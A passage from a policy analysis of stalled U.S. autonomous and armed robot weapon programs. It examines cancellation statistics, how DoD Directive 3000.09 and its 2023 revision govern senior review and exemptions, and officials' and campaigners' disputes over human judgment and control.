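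Histories of military robots seldom mention how many other weapons the Pentagon cancelled in the same years. McNicol counted every major program that entered full engineering development between fiscal years 1965 and 2009, and classed a program as cancelled if it produced no finished weapons except for testing. The Decker-Wagner panel examined 40 of the Army's largest programs.

| Programs counted | Source | Number | Share cancelled |
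|---|---|---|---|
| All major programs, 1965–2009 | McNicol | 311 | 19% |
| Army | McNicol | 77 | 25% |
| Air Force | McNicol | 78 | 15% |
| Navy | McNicol | 110 | 13% |
| Joint programs | McNicol | 46 | 28% |
| Army sample, examined in 2010 | U.S. Army | 40 | 23% |

The Pentagon has cancelled about one major program in five, and the Army about one in four. Half of the cancellations in McNicol's data came within 4.8 years of Milestone B. The office of the Secretary of Defense initiated about 40 percent of them, the services 36 percent, and Congress and the White House the rest. Where McNicol could estimate the growth in unit cost, it was at least 50 percent in 10 of 25 cancelled programs and 43 of 156 completed ones. The difference is not statistically significant, and cost data were missing for more than half of the cancelled programs. The Pentagon has finished many weapons that went far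 over budget, so cost alone may not explain why a robot was cancelled, even when an official says it was too expensive.

Not counting Future Combat Systems, the Army lost $13.2 billion of development money on the cancelled programs that the Decker-Wagner panel tabulated for 1995 to 2009. About three quarters of that went to crewed vehicles and aircraft, including $5.9 billion for the Comanche helicopter and $2.8 billion for the Crusader howitzer. Of the rest, $1.7 billion went to SADARM and BAT, two munitions designed to find armored vehicles by themselves after release. The Army cancelled them in 2002 and 2003, around the time it cancelled Crusader and Comanche.

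The pattern has continued with the Booker, which had taken seven years, and with other programs. GAO reported in 2026 that the Navy had cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after years of design trouble. The Space Force ended a new control system for GPS satellites in April 2026 after 13 years and more than $7 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Army cancelled light tanks in 1996 and 2025, and neither decision is taken as evidence that it objects to tanks.

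### Did autonomous weapons fare worse?

The available figures don't show whether uncrewed programs fail more often than crewed ones. McNicol's tables divide programs by service, not by whether the system carried a crew. His count also begins at Milestone B, and many of the twelve stalled programs never got that far. SWORDS was a small purchase, while LOCAAS, J-UCAS and Golden Horde ended as demonstrations. Demonstrations often fail to become programs, with or without a crew, but none of these sources gives a rate.

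A fair comparison would also have to include the armed robots and self-guiding weapons that succeeded. The Bard review comes closest. In it, 14 of 30 systems (47 percent) were cancelled or inactive, more than double McNicol's rate, but not all of the 14 were failures, and several were experiments that were never going to become major programs. Robots may well fail more often, but immature technology could explain that as easily as distrust.

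### Is a low priority a judgment about autonomy?

On this evidence, much of the stall came from ordinary program failure rather than restraint about autonomy. People were to control the Robotic Combat Vehicle's weapons and choose the targets for NLOS-LS, so the Army had no autonomous weapon to object to in either program. The Army was also failing to finish a quarter of its major programs.

One reply is that officials decide which programs to protect when money runs short, so if they keep ranking robots near the bottom, that shows what they think of robots. The cuts of May 2025 give this some support, because the Army stopped the robot while saying it wanted to speed up a crewed replacement for the Bradley fighting vehicle and a new version of the Abrams tank. The buying process also favors programs that are already large. GAO says officials rush to commit money so that they don't lose it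 to another program, and McNicol argues that a program priced unrealistically low can expect the Pentagon to find the extra money eventually if it makes reasonable technical progress. A small robot project with no contract and few supporters in Congress is an easy place to find that money.

The reply is partly right, but it treats two different judgments as one. An official may rank a robot low because it drives badly across country and costs $3 million, or because a machine should not be trusted with a weapon. Only the second reason is a restraint on autonomy in any strong sense. The record supports the first reason for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, since the Army came back within months to ask for a cheaper robot. The low ranking of UCLASS, the Navy's armed drone, may have had more to do with pilots.

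Official explanations will not settle the harder cases. The Decker-Wagner panel found that the Army's recorded reasons for cancelling programs were too general and sometimes contradicted what panel members knew from working on the programs. The Army usually cited "affordability" or a "change in priorities". Those words could cover an officer's unease about LOCAAS as easily as a real shortage of money, but the Army also used them for helicopters and howitzers, so they are not evidence of unease. The Air Force's demand for a data link on LOCAAS is better evidence of unease.

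Lack of money held back armed robots only while they were expensive for what they could do and nobody who controlled the budget had made them a priority.

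## How the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 works and what it has stopped

Pentagon officials wrote Directive 3000.09 specifically to address machines choosing targets. Budget cuts and efforts to protect pilots' jobs had other aims. The directive works like a permit system, and no weapon needed a permit for at least the first six years.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted it and later reviewed the revised version line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). When the original was signed, autonomous weapons were still largely science fiction (Kahn, 2023). Human Rights Watch, one of the directive's main critics, credits the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy.

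The directive's stated purpose was to make failures that lead to unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that the operator did not mean to attack) less likely and less harmful. Kahn writes in *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* that this included accidents that might start a conflict or make one worse. The directive's long list of possible causes includes human error, confusing controls, software mistakes, jamming, decoys and hacking. That list would cover both the misunderstanding that led a Patriot battery to shoot down Nathan White's jet and the wrong file that someone loaded into Golden Horde. The 2023 version adds that reducing failures does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

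The directive is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it on their own, as Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) pointed out. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) was also set to expire on November 21, 2022 unless renewed. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the renewal, told Breaking Defense that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the renewal.

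### What every weapon has to meet

The directive binds the whole Defense Department and covers a weapon from design to use in war. It does not bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch notes, although the CIA has flown armed drones for two decades. It also exempts cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided bombs and munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems.

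The directive also doesn't cover laboratory work, so a military service can build and fly an experimental weapon that picks its own targets without permission under the policy. The service needs permission before it begins formal development, which for a major program means Milestone B.

Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" because the right level differs from one weapon or situation to another. A person does not have to approve each target. Someone who studies an area, decides that an attack there would be lawful and launches an autonomous weapon into it may have exercised enough judgment.

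The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions from an operator.

The directive's testing rules apply no matter how the military buys the weapon. Developers must test it in realistic conditions, look for unanticipated behavior, and check that it resists hacking. For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Any change after the main operational test requires more testing to show that the safety features still work.

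None of these rules contains a number. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and the directive leaves the "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for officials to set later. Officials could therefore set very different thresholds and still claim to be following the directive. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, while showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

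### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, any one of the three officials can block the weapon.

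The first review mostly covers plans. Officials check that the design limits where and for how long the weapon attacks and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that the service has a plan for testing it. At the second review, before fielding, they look for results, including trained operators and controls that those operators understand. The Department of Defense defines fielding as any operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon a prototype and using it in combat.

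Four classes of weapon skip senior review, though they still have to meet the general requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against equipment, such as missiles, when an attack comes too fast or in too large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment;
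- autonomous weapons that act on equipment without killing or physical force, such as some radar jammers.

The Deputy Secretary can waive senior review in urgent cases, though the directive does not define urgency. A waiver removes only the three officials' approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive's separate rules on testing and human judgment still apply, as does the services' general duty to have lawyers review new weapons.

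### Four weapons in the flow chart

The 2023 version includes a full-page chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. A close-in defense gun on a crewed warship, such as the Phalanx, is one of the easier cases. It is exempt because people supervise it and it defends the ship's crew against fast missiles.

Before 2023, the Navy would have needed senior review to put the same gun on an uncrewed vessel, but now it would not. The wording for uncrewed vessels is also looser, since it does not limit the gun to countering fast or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. Under this exemption, the drone could not target people, but it could fire on an enemy tank, which usually has people inside.

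A loitering munition that flies to a target chosen by a person is semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need senior review. It can steer itself for the last stretch without losing this exemption. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, that could keep chasing the selected target after the radio link failed. A munition loses the exemption if it also has a mode designed to choose its own targets, even if crews expect to use that mode rarely.

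In practice, the service that wants a weapon decides whether it has such a mode. The services submit the weapons they think need review, and a working group of officials advises them if asked. Pentagon buying rules are supposed to require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch asks for more clarity about who makes that decision. The request is reasonable, because a weapon wrongly judged exempt would never reach the three officials.

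A munition that searches an area and attacks vehicles it classifies, as LOCAAS was meant to do, needs both senior review approvals. Its operator chooses the area and perhaps the type of vehicle, but a type of vehicle does not count as a specific target group, so the weapon is not semi-autonomous. None of the exemptions applies either, because the weapon is lethal and is used to attack rather than defend. But an American crew that fired the same munition only at groups of vehicles the crew had already found, as the RAF did with Brimstone near Sebha, could argue that the weapon was semi-autonomous and did not need the approvals.

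If the officials approve the searching munition and engineers later retrain it to recognize a different army's vehicles, the engineers have to test it again. They need new approvals, before development and before fielding, only if the change is substantial enough to take the weapon outside what the officials approved. That change can be in the software, the target list, the mission, the surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures. A modest update could therefore require a new review if those countermeasures have changed a great deal since the last review.

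The directive does not specify how much change counts as substantial. It also requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, which suggests that updates would be frequent. A program manager in a war would have strong reasons to call each update minor, or to ask for an approval broad enough to cover all of them.

### What the 2023 version changed

Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the update was "not a major policy change", and Kahn agreed that it mainly clarified the policy. The structure stayed the same, but several details changed, and some of them matter to a service that wants an autonomous weapon.

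| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; research chief, then acquisition chief; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Exempt defensive weapons | On the crewed ship, vehicle or base they protect; may not target people | May also protect a base from elsewhere over a network, or protect uncrewed vehicles; may target only equipment |
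| Armed drone that loses its radio link | Must not go on to select new targets | No such rule, but a weapon with any autonomous mode is not exempt as semi-autonomous |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule on repeating senior review | New senior review if the change is substantial |
| Asking for a waiver | Three officials; legal review cannot be waived | Any one of four officials; no mention of legal review |
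| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The new version of the directive is stricter than the 2012 text in some ways and looser in others. It tightens the rule on modified weapons and now requires attacks to be limited to a geographic area as well as a period of time, but it widens the exemptions. It also adds the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which call for AI that is traceable and that people can switch off if it behaves in unintended ways.

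Breaking Defense suggested that the wider exemption for networked defenses would let a weapon fire even if its remote supervisor had lost contact. That may be too pessimistic, because the exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which by definition an operator must be able to stop before they do unacceptable damage. But the directive does not settle what a defensive weapon should do while the link is down, and an enemy would have good reason to jam the link just before an attack.

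The most useful change for the services may have been procedural. Scharre said the old version required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to contact. The new version added the chart and the working group. The group can tell a program office whether its weapon needs review and help it prepare.

### Human Rights Watch and the officials' replies

On January 30, 2023, five days after the release of the directive's new version, a Pentagon official took questions from campaigners on condition of anonymity. Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School later published a detailed criticism of the new version. Many of their criticisms concerned wording.

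Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will" throughout the directive. The official said the change was to match the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

The removal of several mentions of "control" mattered more. In international talks, many governments want a rule that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, and the United States has repeatedly objected to the word. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to keep only judgment. Human Rights Watch replied that control includes the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it. The two do differ, because a person can exercise careful judgment before launching a munition and then have no way to call it back.

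Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The old one covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that a weapon might hit its intended target and destroy a water system next to it without this counting as a failure. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so the new one would still cover the worst of these cases, which weakens the objection.

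The phrase "sufficient confidence", which critics called weaker than "ensure", describes more accurately what testing can do, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But outsiders can't see how much confidence officials accept as sufficient.

The largest disagreement was about the directive's purpose. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people, and the directive bans neither. It requires senior review of autonomous weapons designed to kill people, but the Deputy Secretary could waive that review. Mary Wareham, the first coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz did not really dispute this, saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon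 system".

### The record of the reviews

The clearest public statement about how often officials have used senior review came out of a dispute over ATLAS, a different kind of system. In early 2019 the Army advertised for help with this software, which was meant to let the crews of ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster. After headlines described AI-powered killing machines, the Army left the program unchanged but added a paragraph to the advertisement promising to follow Directive 3000.09, and insisted that a person would always decide whether to fire.

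When Breaking Defense asked about the directive that March, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith answered, "To date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." The publication later noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver.

The review process still appeared to be unused several years later. In November 2022, ten years after Carter signed the directive, the Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that the Pentagon was still writing a handbook to guide senior officials. In early 2023 the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* concluded that the review had apparently never taken place, but noted that the Pentagon disclosed little.

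After that the Pentagon stopped giving a plain answer. The official who briefed campaigners in January 2023 said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons might need review but would not discuss any of them. In August a senior Pentagon official who worked on AI told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and said the details were classified. This is the best public evidence that at least one weapon has entered review since 2019, but "that process" could also mean setting up the working group and its procedures.

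Congress has since required the Pentagon to report more to it. A law for fiscal 2024 gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 law gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the committees of any waiver. According to the summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, the notice must identify the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its duration.

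The yearly reports do not appear to be public, though a few members of Congress may know whether senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

### Did it stop anything?

The directive had little to do with why the twelve programs stalled. Six of them, including LOCAAS and SWORDS, ended before Carter signed it. Fire Shadow was British and the Uran-9 was Russian, so it didn't cover them. Of the remaining four, UCLASS and the Robotic Combat Vehicle left the choice of targets to people, so neither needed senior review. Golden Horde never left the laboratory stage. Replicator, whose details are secret, is the only one the review might have hindered.

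That supports the view that the directive restrained nothing. Breaking Defense came close to this conclusion in 2019, arguing that the real barrier was cultural and that the American military lacked autonomous killing machines because it did not want them. Officers repeatedly told its reporter that they wanted AI to help soldiers, mostly with logistics and maintenance, not to replace them. If the barrier was cultural, the directive described what officers already thought.

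The review can also work by discouraging people from applying. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the process "incredibly rigorous". Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must agree, twice, through a procedure nobody has tried. A program manager can avoid this by keeping a person in charge of targets. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the ambiguity of the directive's old version made approval harder to get. Some people may also have held back because they believed the policy required a "human in the loop". The directive does not contain that phrase, and in 2019 Smith asked a reporter not to use it. Yet in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If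 the department's own officials describe the rule this way, engineers and officers could easily have thought it ruled out more than it does.

This explanation is plausible, but no known document shows a service dropping an idea because it expected to fail the review. Watts described senior officers' reluctance over LOCAAS in 2007, five years before the directive. The same reluctance, rather than the review, could explain why nobody brought such a weapon forward after 2012.

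Other readers think the directive was mainly a way to get autonomous weapons approved. Klare said the 2023 version gives managers "a green light" because they know which criteria they have to satisfy. Scharre made a milder point in 2019, saying of the policy, "It's not a red light". He thought it authorized certain defensive weapons and sent the rest to senior officials, who could approve them. On this view, a careful procedure protects the program manager, because an officer who follows it and then has an accident is in a better position than the Patriot director who gave an ambiguous order in 2003.

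If the old procedure had been discouraging proposals, the clearer 2023 version should have brought more weapons to review, even if officers felt the same about autonomy. The August 2023 remark to DefenseScoop fits that prediction. But Hicks announced Replicator the same month, and the war in Ukraine was giving every service new reasons to want autonomy, so we can't tell from the timing which of these mattered.

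The directive probably didn't stop any particular weapon before 2019, mainly because the services weren't asking for the kind of weapon it covers, though it may have helped keep them from asking. Since 2023, its wording has made approval easier to seek, and its exemptions let more weapons through without approval. People outside the government still don't know what the three officials do with a weapon that a service badly wants.

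### The overdue rewrite

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on September 3, and no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December. The work may be continuing, since the law requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of a change but not to publish it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warned that a hurried rewrite could lead to attacks on American or allied troops. One of his six questions was whether adversaries might cause such accidents on purpose. An enemy who tricked an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country might persuade that country to close its bases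 to American forces. Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were crossing their territory.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that Gallego wanted answers by June 26. He had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after writing. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the policy said, but he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

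The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the Pentagon's existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also bar the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The committee passed over several rival bills, including Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

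If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish senior review by rewriting its own policy. The bill might also be stricter than the directive in one respect, because the draft requires weapons to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. If that applies to every autonomous weapon, a munition that searches an area without a radio link would have trouble complying, although the three officials could approve it under the present directive. The test requirements could be harder to enforce, because the draft assigns weapons checks to DOT&E, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

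The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in mid-June, and it seems not to have become law by the end of November. The committee's draft would have ordered the creation of a command similar to the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. But the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not act, according to a November 30 memo that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In that case, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already has.

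The rewrite will need to specify who submits the new command's weapons for senior review. The 2023 version gives that job to the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. If the new command buys its own drones, the directive would still apply to them, but it would be unclear who should submit them. The rewrite could also keep senior review but weaken the policy by adding exemptions, as the 2023 version did.

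The directive could hold back an autonomous weapon only if the service that wanted the weapon decided it needed approval and senior officials were willing to refuse it. The directive also depended on Pentagon leaders choosing to keep a rule they could waive or rewrite.

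## The argument in doctrine over who decides to kill

Pentagon leaders have often explained in public who may decide to kill, using words that Directive 3000.09 doesn't contain. Officers hear these speeches and testimony far more often than they read the directive. These statements work as doctrine, the official account of how a force plans to fight, and could discourage a weapon that the written policy allows.

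### Advisers who wanted more autonomy

In July 2012, four months before Carter signed the directive, the Pentagon's scientific advisers complained that the military was using too little autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argued that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders imagine computers running out of control, and that this fear sometimes kept useful software out of service. It listed neglected functions that did not involve killing, including automatic takeoff and landing, route planning, and flying home when the radio link fails.

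The board thought operators had some reason for their distrust. The Pentagon had rushed robots into recent wars without enough training, and the software had not been formally tested because demand was urgent. The board also linked badly designed automation to friendly-fire deaths.

The Defense Science Board's 2012 report "The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems" recommended that the Pentagon stop using "levels of autonomy", which rank machines on a scale from manual to independent, because one aircraft can fly itself while a person controls everything else. It called for designers to specify instead which decisions belong to the computer and which to people, for each phase of a mission and each level of command. This approach would have helped the later argument about weapons, since the important human decision may be made hours before an attack by a commander who never touches the controls.

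The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Pentagon had to speed up its own use and prepare for enemies who would do the same. The board considered trust the central problem. Operators needed to be able to tell when a machine was working outside its competence, and to act when it was.

The second study proposed less about weapons. The board noted that the directive contained "no proscriptions" on developing lethal autonomous weapons, as C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported, but it expected skepticism and resistance. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* found only one specifically deadly use of AI among the recommendations, an experiment in which the Navy and DARPA would lay a minefield of armed underwater drones.

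### Where Work and Selva drew the line

As Deputy Secretary of Defense, Robert Work promoted autonomy in every service but ruled out letting machines decide to kill. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said at a Washington Post event, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) quotes his promise to the New York Times that in decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop".

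In a 2017 talk covered by Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017), Work gave the example of a crew launching a weapon with a list of five permitted targets in order of priority. If the weapon couldn't find the fifth, it would dive into the ocean or destroy itself, because it wasn't authorized to pick another target. Nobody would approve each attack, so the human in the loop was the person who wrote the list.

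A weapon like that could count as semi-autonomous under the directive. Work's public rule was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that picks its own targets. Work himself could waive their review in an urgent case.

In January 2016, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a "terminator conundrum" in a conversation published as the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). He asked how anyone could know with certainty what a machine would do if it could kill and had an intelligence of its own. The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, brought up munitions that would circle over an enemy's likely route and attack when their sensors matched a tank's signature. "They are robotic, but not intelligent," Selva replied. Engineers had written the signature into the code and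 tested it, so they knew how the weapon would behave. If a weapon had learned the signature for itself, he wanted a person to decide on the attack.

LOCAAS might have passed that test, although it plainly met the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. A current drone that learned to recognize tanks from thousands of pictures would need a person's approval, even if it made fewer mistakes than LOCAAS. Better testing might eventually provide the predictability Selva wanted, but even a perfect test record would not have satisfied Work's rule, which concerned who chooses the target.

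Selva, the country's second-highest military officer, took a firmer position before the Senate in July 2017. Senator Gary Peters said that under the directive the Pentagon would not let a machine take lethal action without a human operator in the decision-making loop. The directive contained no such restriction, but Selva didn't correct him. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Selva predicted a "raucous debate" in the department and supported "keeping that restriction". He did not think robots should be "in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He also wanted the military to study such weapons so that it could exploit their weaknesses.

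### One munition under three standards

Suppose a crew marks a square on a map, 5 kilometers on a side, and launches a munition programmed to attack any tank it detects there during the next hour. The munition has no radio link back to the crew.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack. That would rule out this munition but allow a version that sent back a picture of the tank and waited for permission. Some people also use the phrase to mean that a commander ordered the mission. In that sense the munition qualifies, as would almost any weapon that a commander has ordered someone to launch. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommends dropping the phrase because people confuse these two meanings. He adds that it suggests constant supervision, which many existing guided weapons don't have either.

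The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", could allow the munition, since the crew has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. Whether that is enough depends on what the crew knows, including whether civilians have left, whether friendly tanks could drive in, and how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz considers autonomous weapons easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he expects algorithms that find ships and planes to prove themselves sooner than ones that judge whether a person is a combatant. The same munition might therefore meet the standard in empty desert but not at the edge of a town. It would also need senior review, like other munitions that search an area for vehicles.

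"Meaningful human control", campaigners' preferred phrase, has no agreed definition either. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36 wanted Britain to spell out the control that people must keep when they choose to use force against targets "in particular places and at particular points in time". For this munition, the hour-long duration is a bigger problem than the size of the square. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometers per hour can cross the square in 10 minutes, so a crew that studied the area carefully before launch wouldn't know who was in it 40 minutes later. Supporters of this standard would probably reject the munition, or accept it only with a much smaller area and a shorter time.

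It is unsettled how small a weapon's search area must be for the crew that launches it to count as choosing the target. In August 2016 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, described a missile that searches "a few hundred square meters" for an armored vehicle and attacks it. He asked whether that was meaningful human control but did not answer, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). That area is about the size of one or two tennis courts, so a crew that aims at it has more or less chosen the vehicle. The search area planned for each LOCAAS was roughly 100,000 times larger.

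American officials object that "meaningful human control" demands more than ordinary weapons provide. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, told the same meeting that an artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the tube. If a school bus drives into its path, the gunner can do nothing. The comparison is fair for recalling a weapon, but less so for choosing a target. The gunner knows where the shell should land, while the crew of the munition knows only that it will hit something its software classifies as a tank, somewhere within 25 square kilometers.

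"Human in the loop", the oldest of these phrases, is still in use despite officials' attempts to retire it. Horowitz says its absence from the directive "was intentional", yet the Defense Department official who spoke to NOTUS in June 2026 cited the directive as keeping a human in the loop. The official's claim is defensible if the loop includes the commander who orders the mission, but most people who read it in a news story will think someone approves every strike.

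### A British definition that excluded every weapon

In August 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence issued new doctrine on drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. It defined an autonomous system as one that "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, contrasted this with the Pentagon's broader definition. No machine came close to meeting the British definition in 2017, and the ministry wrote in a paper the next year that none would have "ethical or legal autonomy" in the foreseeable future.

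Brimstone's radar mode met the American definition of an autonomous weapon but not the British one, which required a system to understand intent, because the missile only matched radar echoes. Ministers could therefore say that Britain had "no plans to develop or acquire such weapons" without giving up anything the services owned or wanted. Article 36 objected that the promise put no real limit on increasingly autonomous weapons. The rules of engagement did limit Brimstone, and they would have worked the same way under any definition.

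In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and gave the government eight months to change it, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The government refused, although the ministry conceded in its 2018 paper that in technical settings even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. The government later dropped the old wording. According to UNA-UK, a group that campaigns in support of the United Nations, the new policy treats as unacceptable any weapon that selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This standard is about as flexible as the American one.

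The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reports that a later Lords inquiry found the new policy still left Britain without a working definition of autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the government saw no need for one because international humanitarian law already governed such weapons. Doctrine did not stop any particular program under the new policy or under the earlier definition, which covered no weapon.

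### Officers who believed in a ban

American doctrine may have had more effect because people misunderstood it. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, while some campaigners seemed to suspect a secret stockpile. But one campaigning group, Human Rights Watch, described the 2012 directive as the world's first moratorium on such weapons, an error that Lawfare later criticized. The directive itself caused part of the confusion. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the new version made clear that its exemptions were exemptions from senior review, "rather than a list of what you can or can't do".

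Some officers in important jobs misunderstood the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's office for defense against small drones, said policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point. Gregory Allen of CSIS replied that no such rule existed, and that the directive expressly exempted Pelini's kind of defense from senior review. Two months later General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said he believed current policy required a human in any decision to kill a person.

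Kendall had made a similar mistake in 2016 when he said that "meaningful human control over lethal systems" was Pentagon policy. He was then the under secretary for acquisition, one of the three officials who had to approve an autonomous weapon. If a service had asked for the first approval that year, he might have applied a standard that the United States was resisting in international talks.

Pelini's case is the strongest evidence of a real effect. His office set requirements for weapons that have to react quickly to swarms of drones, so a false belief about the rules could have led it to ask for slower weapons. But Allen names no defense that the office delayed or weakened. Horowitz says that such myths became real barriers, but he gives no example of a stalled program either. He also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since it blames people's misreadings rather than a policy that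 his office had revised.

### Doctrine that followed the decisions

The timing is the main reason to doubt that doctrine had much effect. The Defense Science Board and Watts had described military leaders' unease about autonomy before the directive existed. Work and Selva made their statements in 2016 and 2017, after at least half of the twelve stalled programs had ended.

The Pentagon's later planning documents described its arsenal more than they restricted it. According to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), a 2018 roadmap for uncrewed systems reported that the department had no weapon that could find, select and attack targets without an operator's input. The roadmap didn't rule out having one later.

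The dispute over ATLAS, the Army's targeting aid for vehicle crews, followed the same pattern in 2019. After the press coverage, the Army added a paragraph to its advertisement but didn't change the project. The crew was always supposed to fire, and the new paragraph may have stated what the engineers already intended, so this isn't evidence of bad faith.

Doctrine could still have kept an older reluctance alive. An officer who distrusted a machine's judgment could say that policy required a human in the loop, which is easier than arguing the case, and a colleague who had heard the deputy secretary say the same thing would have little reason to check. This would help explain why the belief survived the 2023 revision, but it is a guess. Nobody has published evidence that would confirm it, such as a record of a requirement rejected because of the supposed ban.

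### Officials who thought caution was the danger

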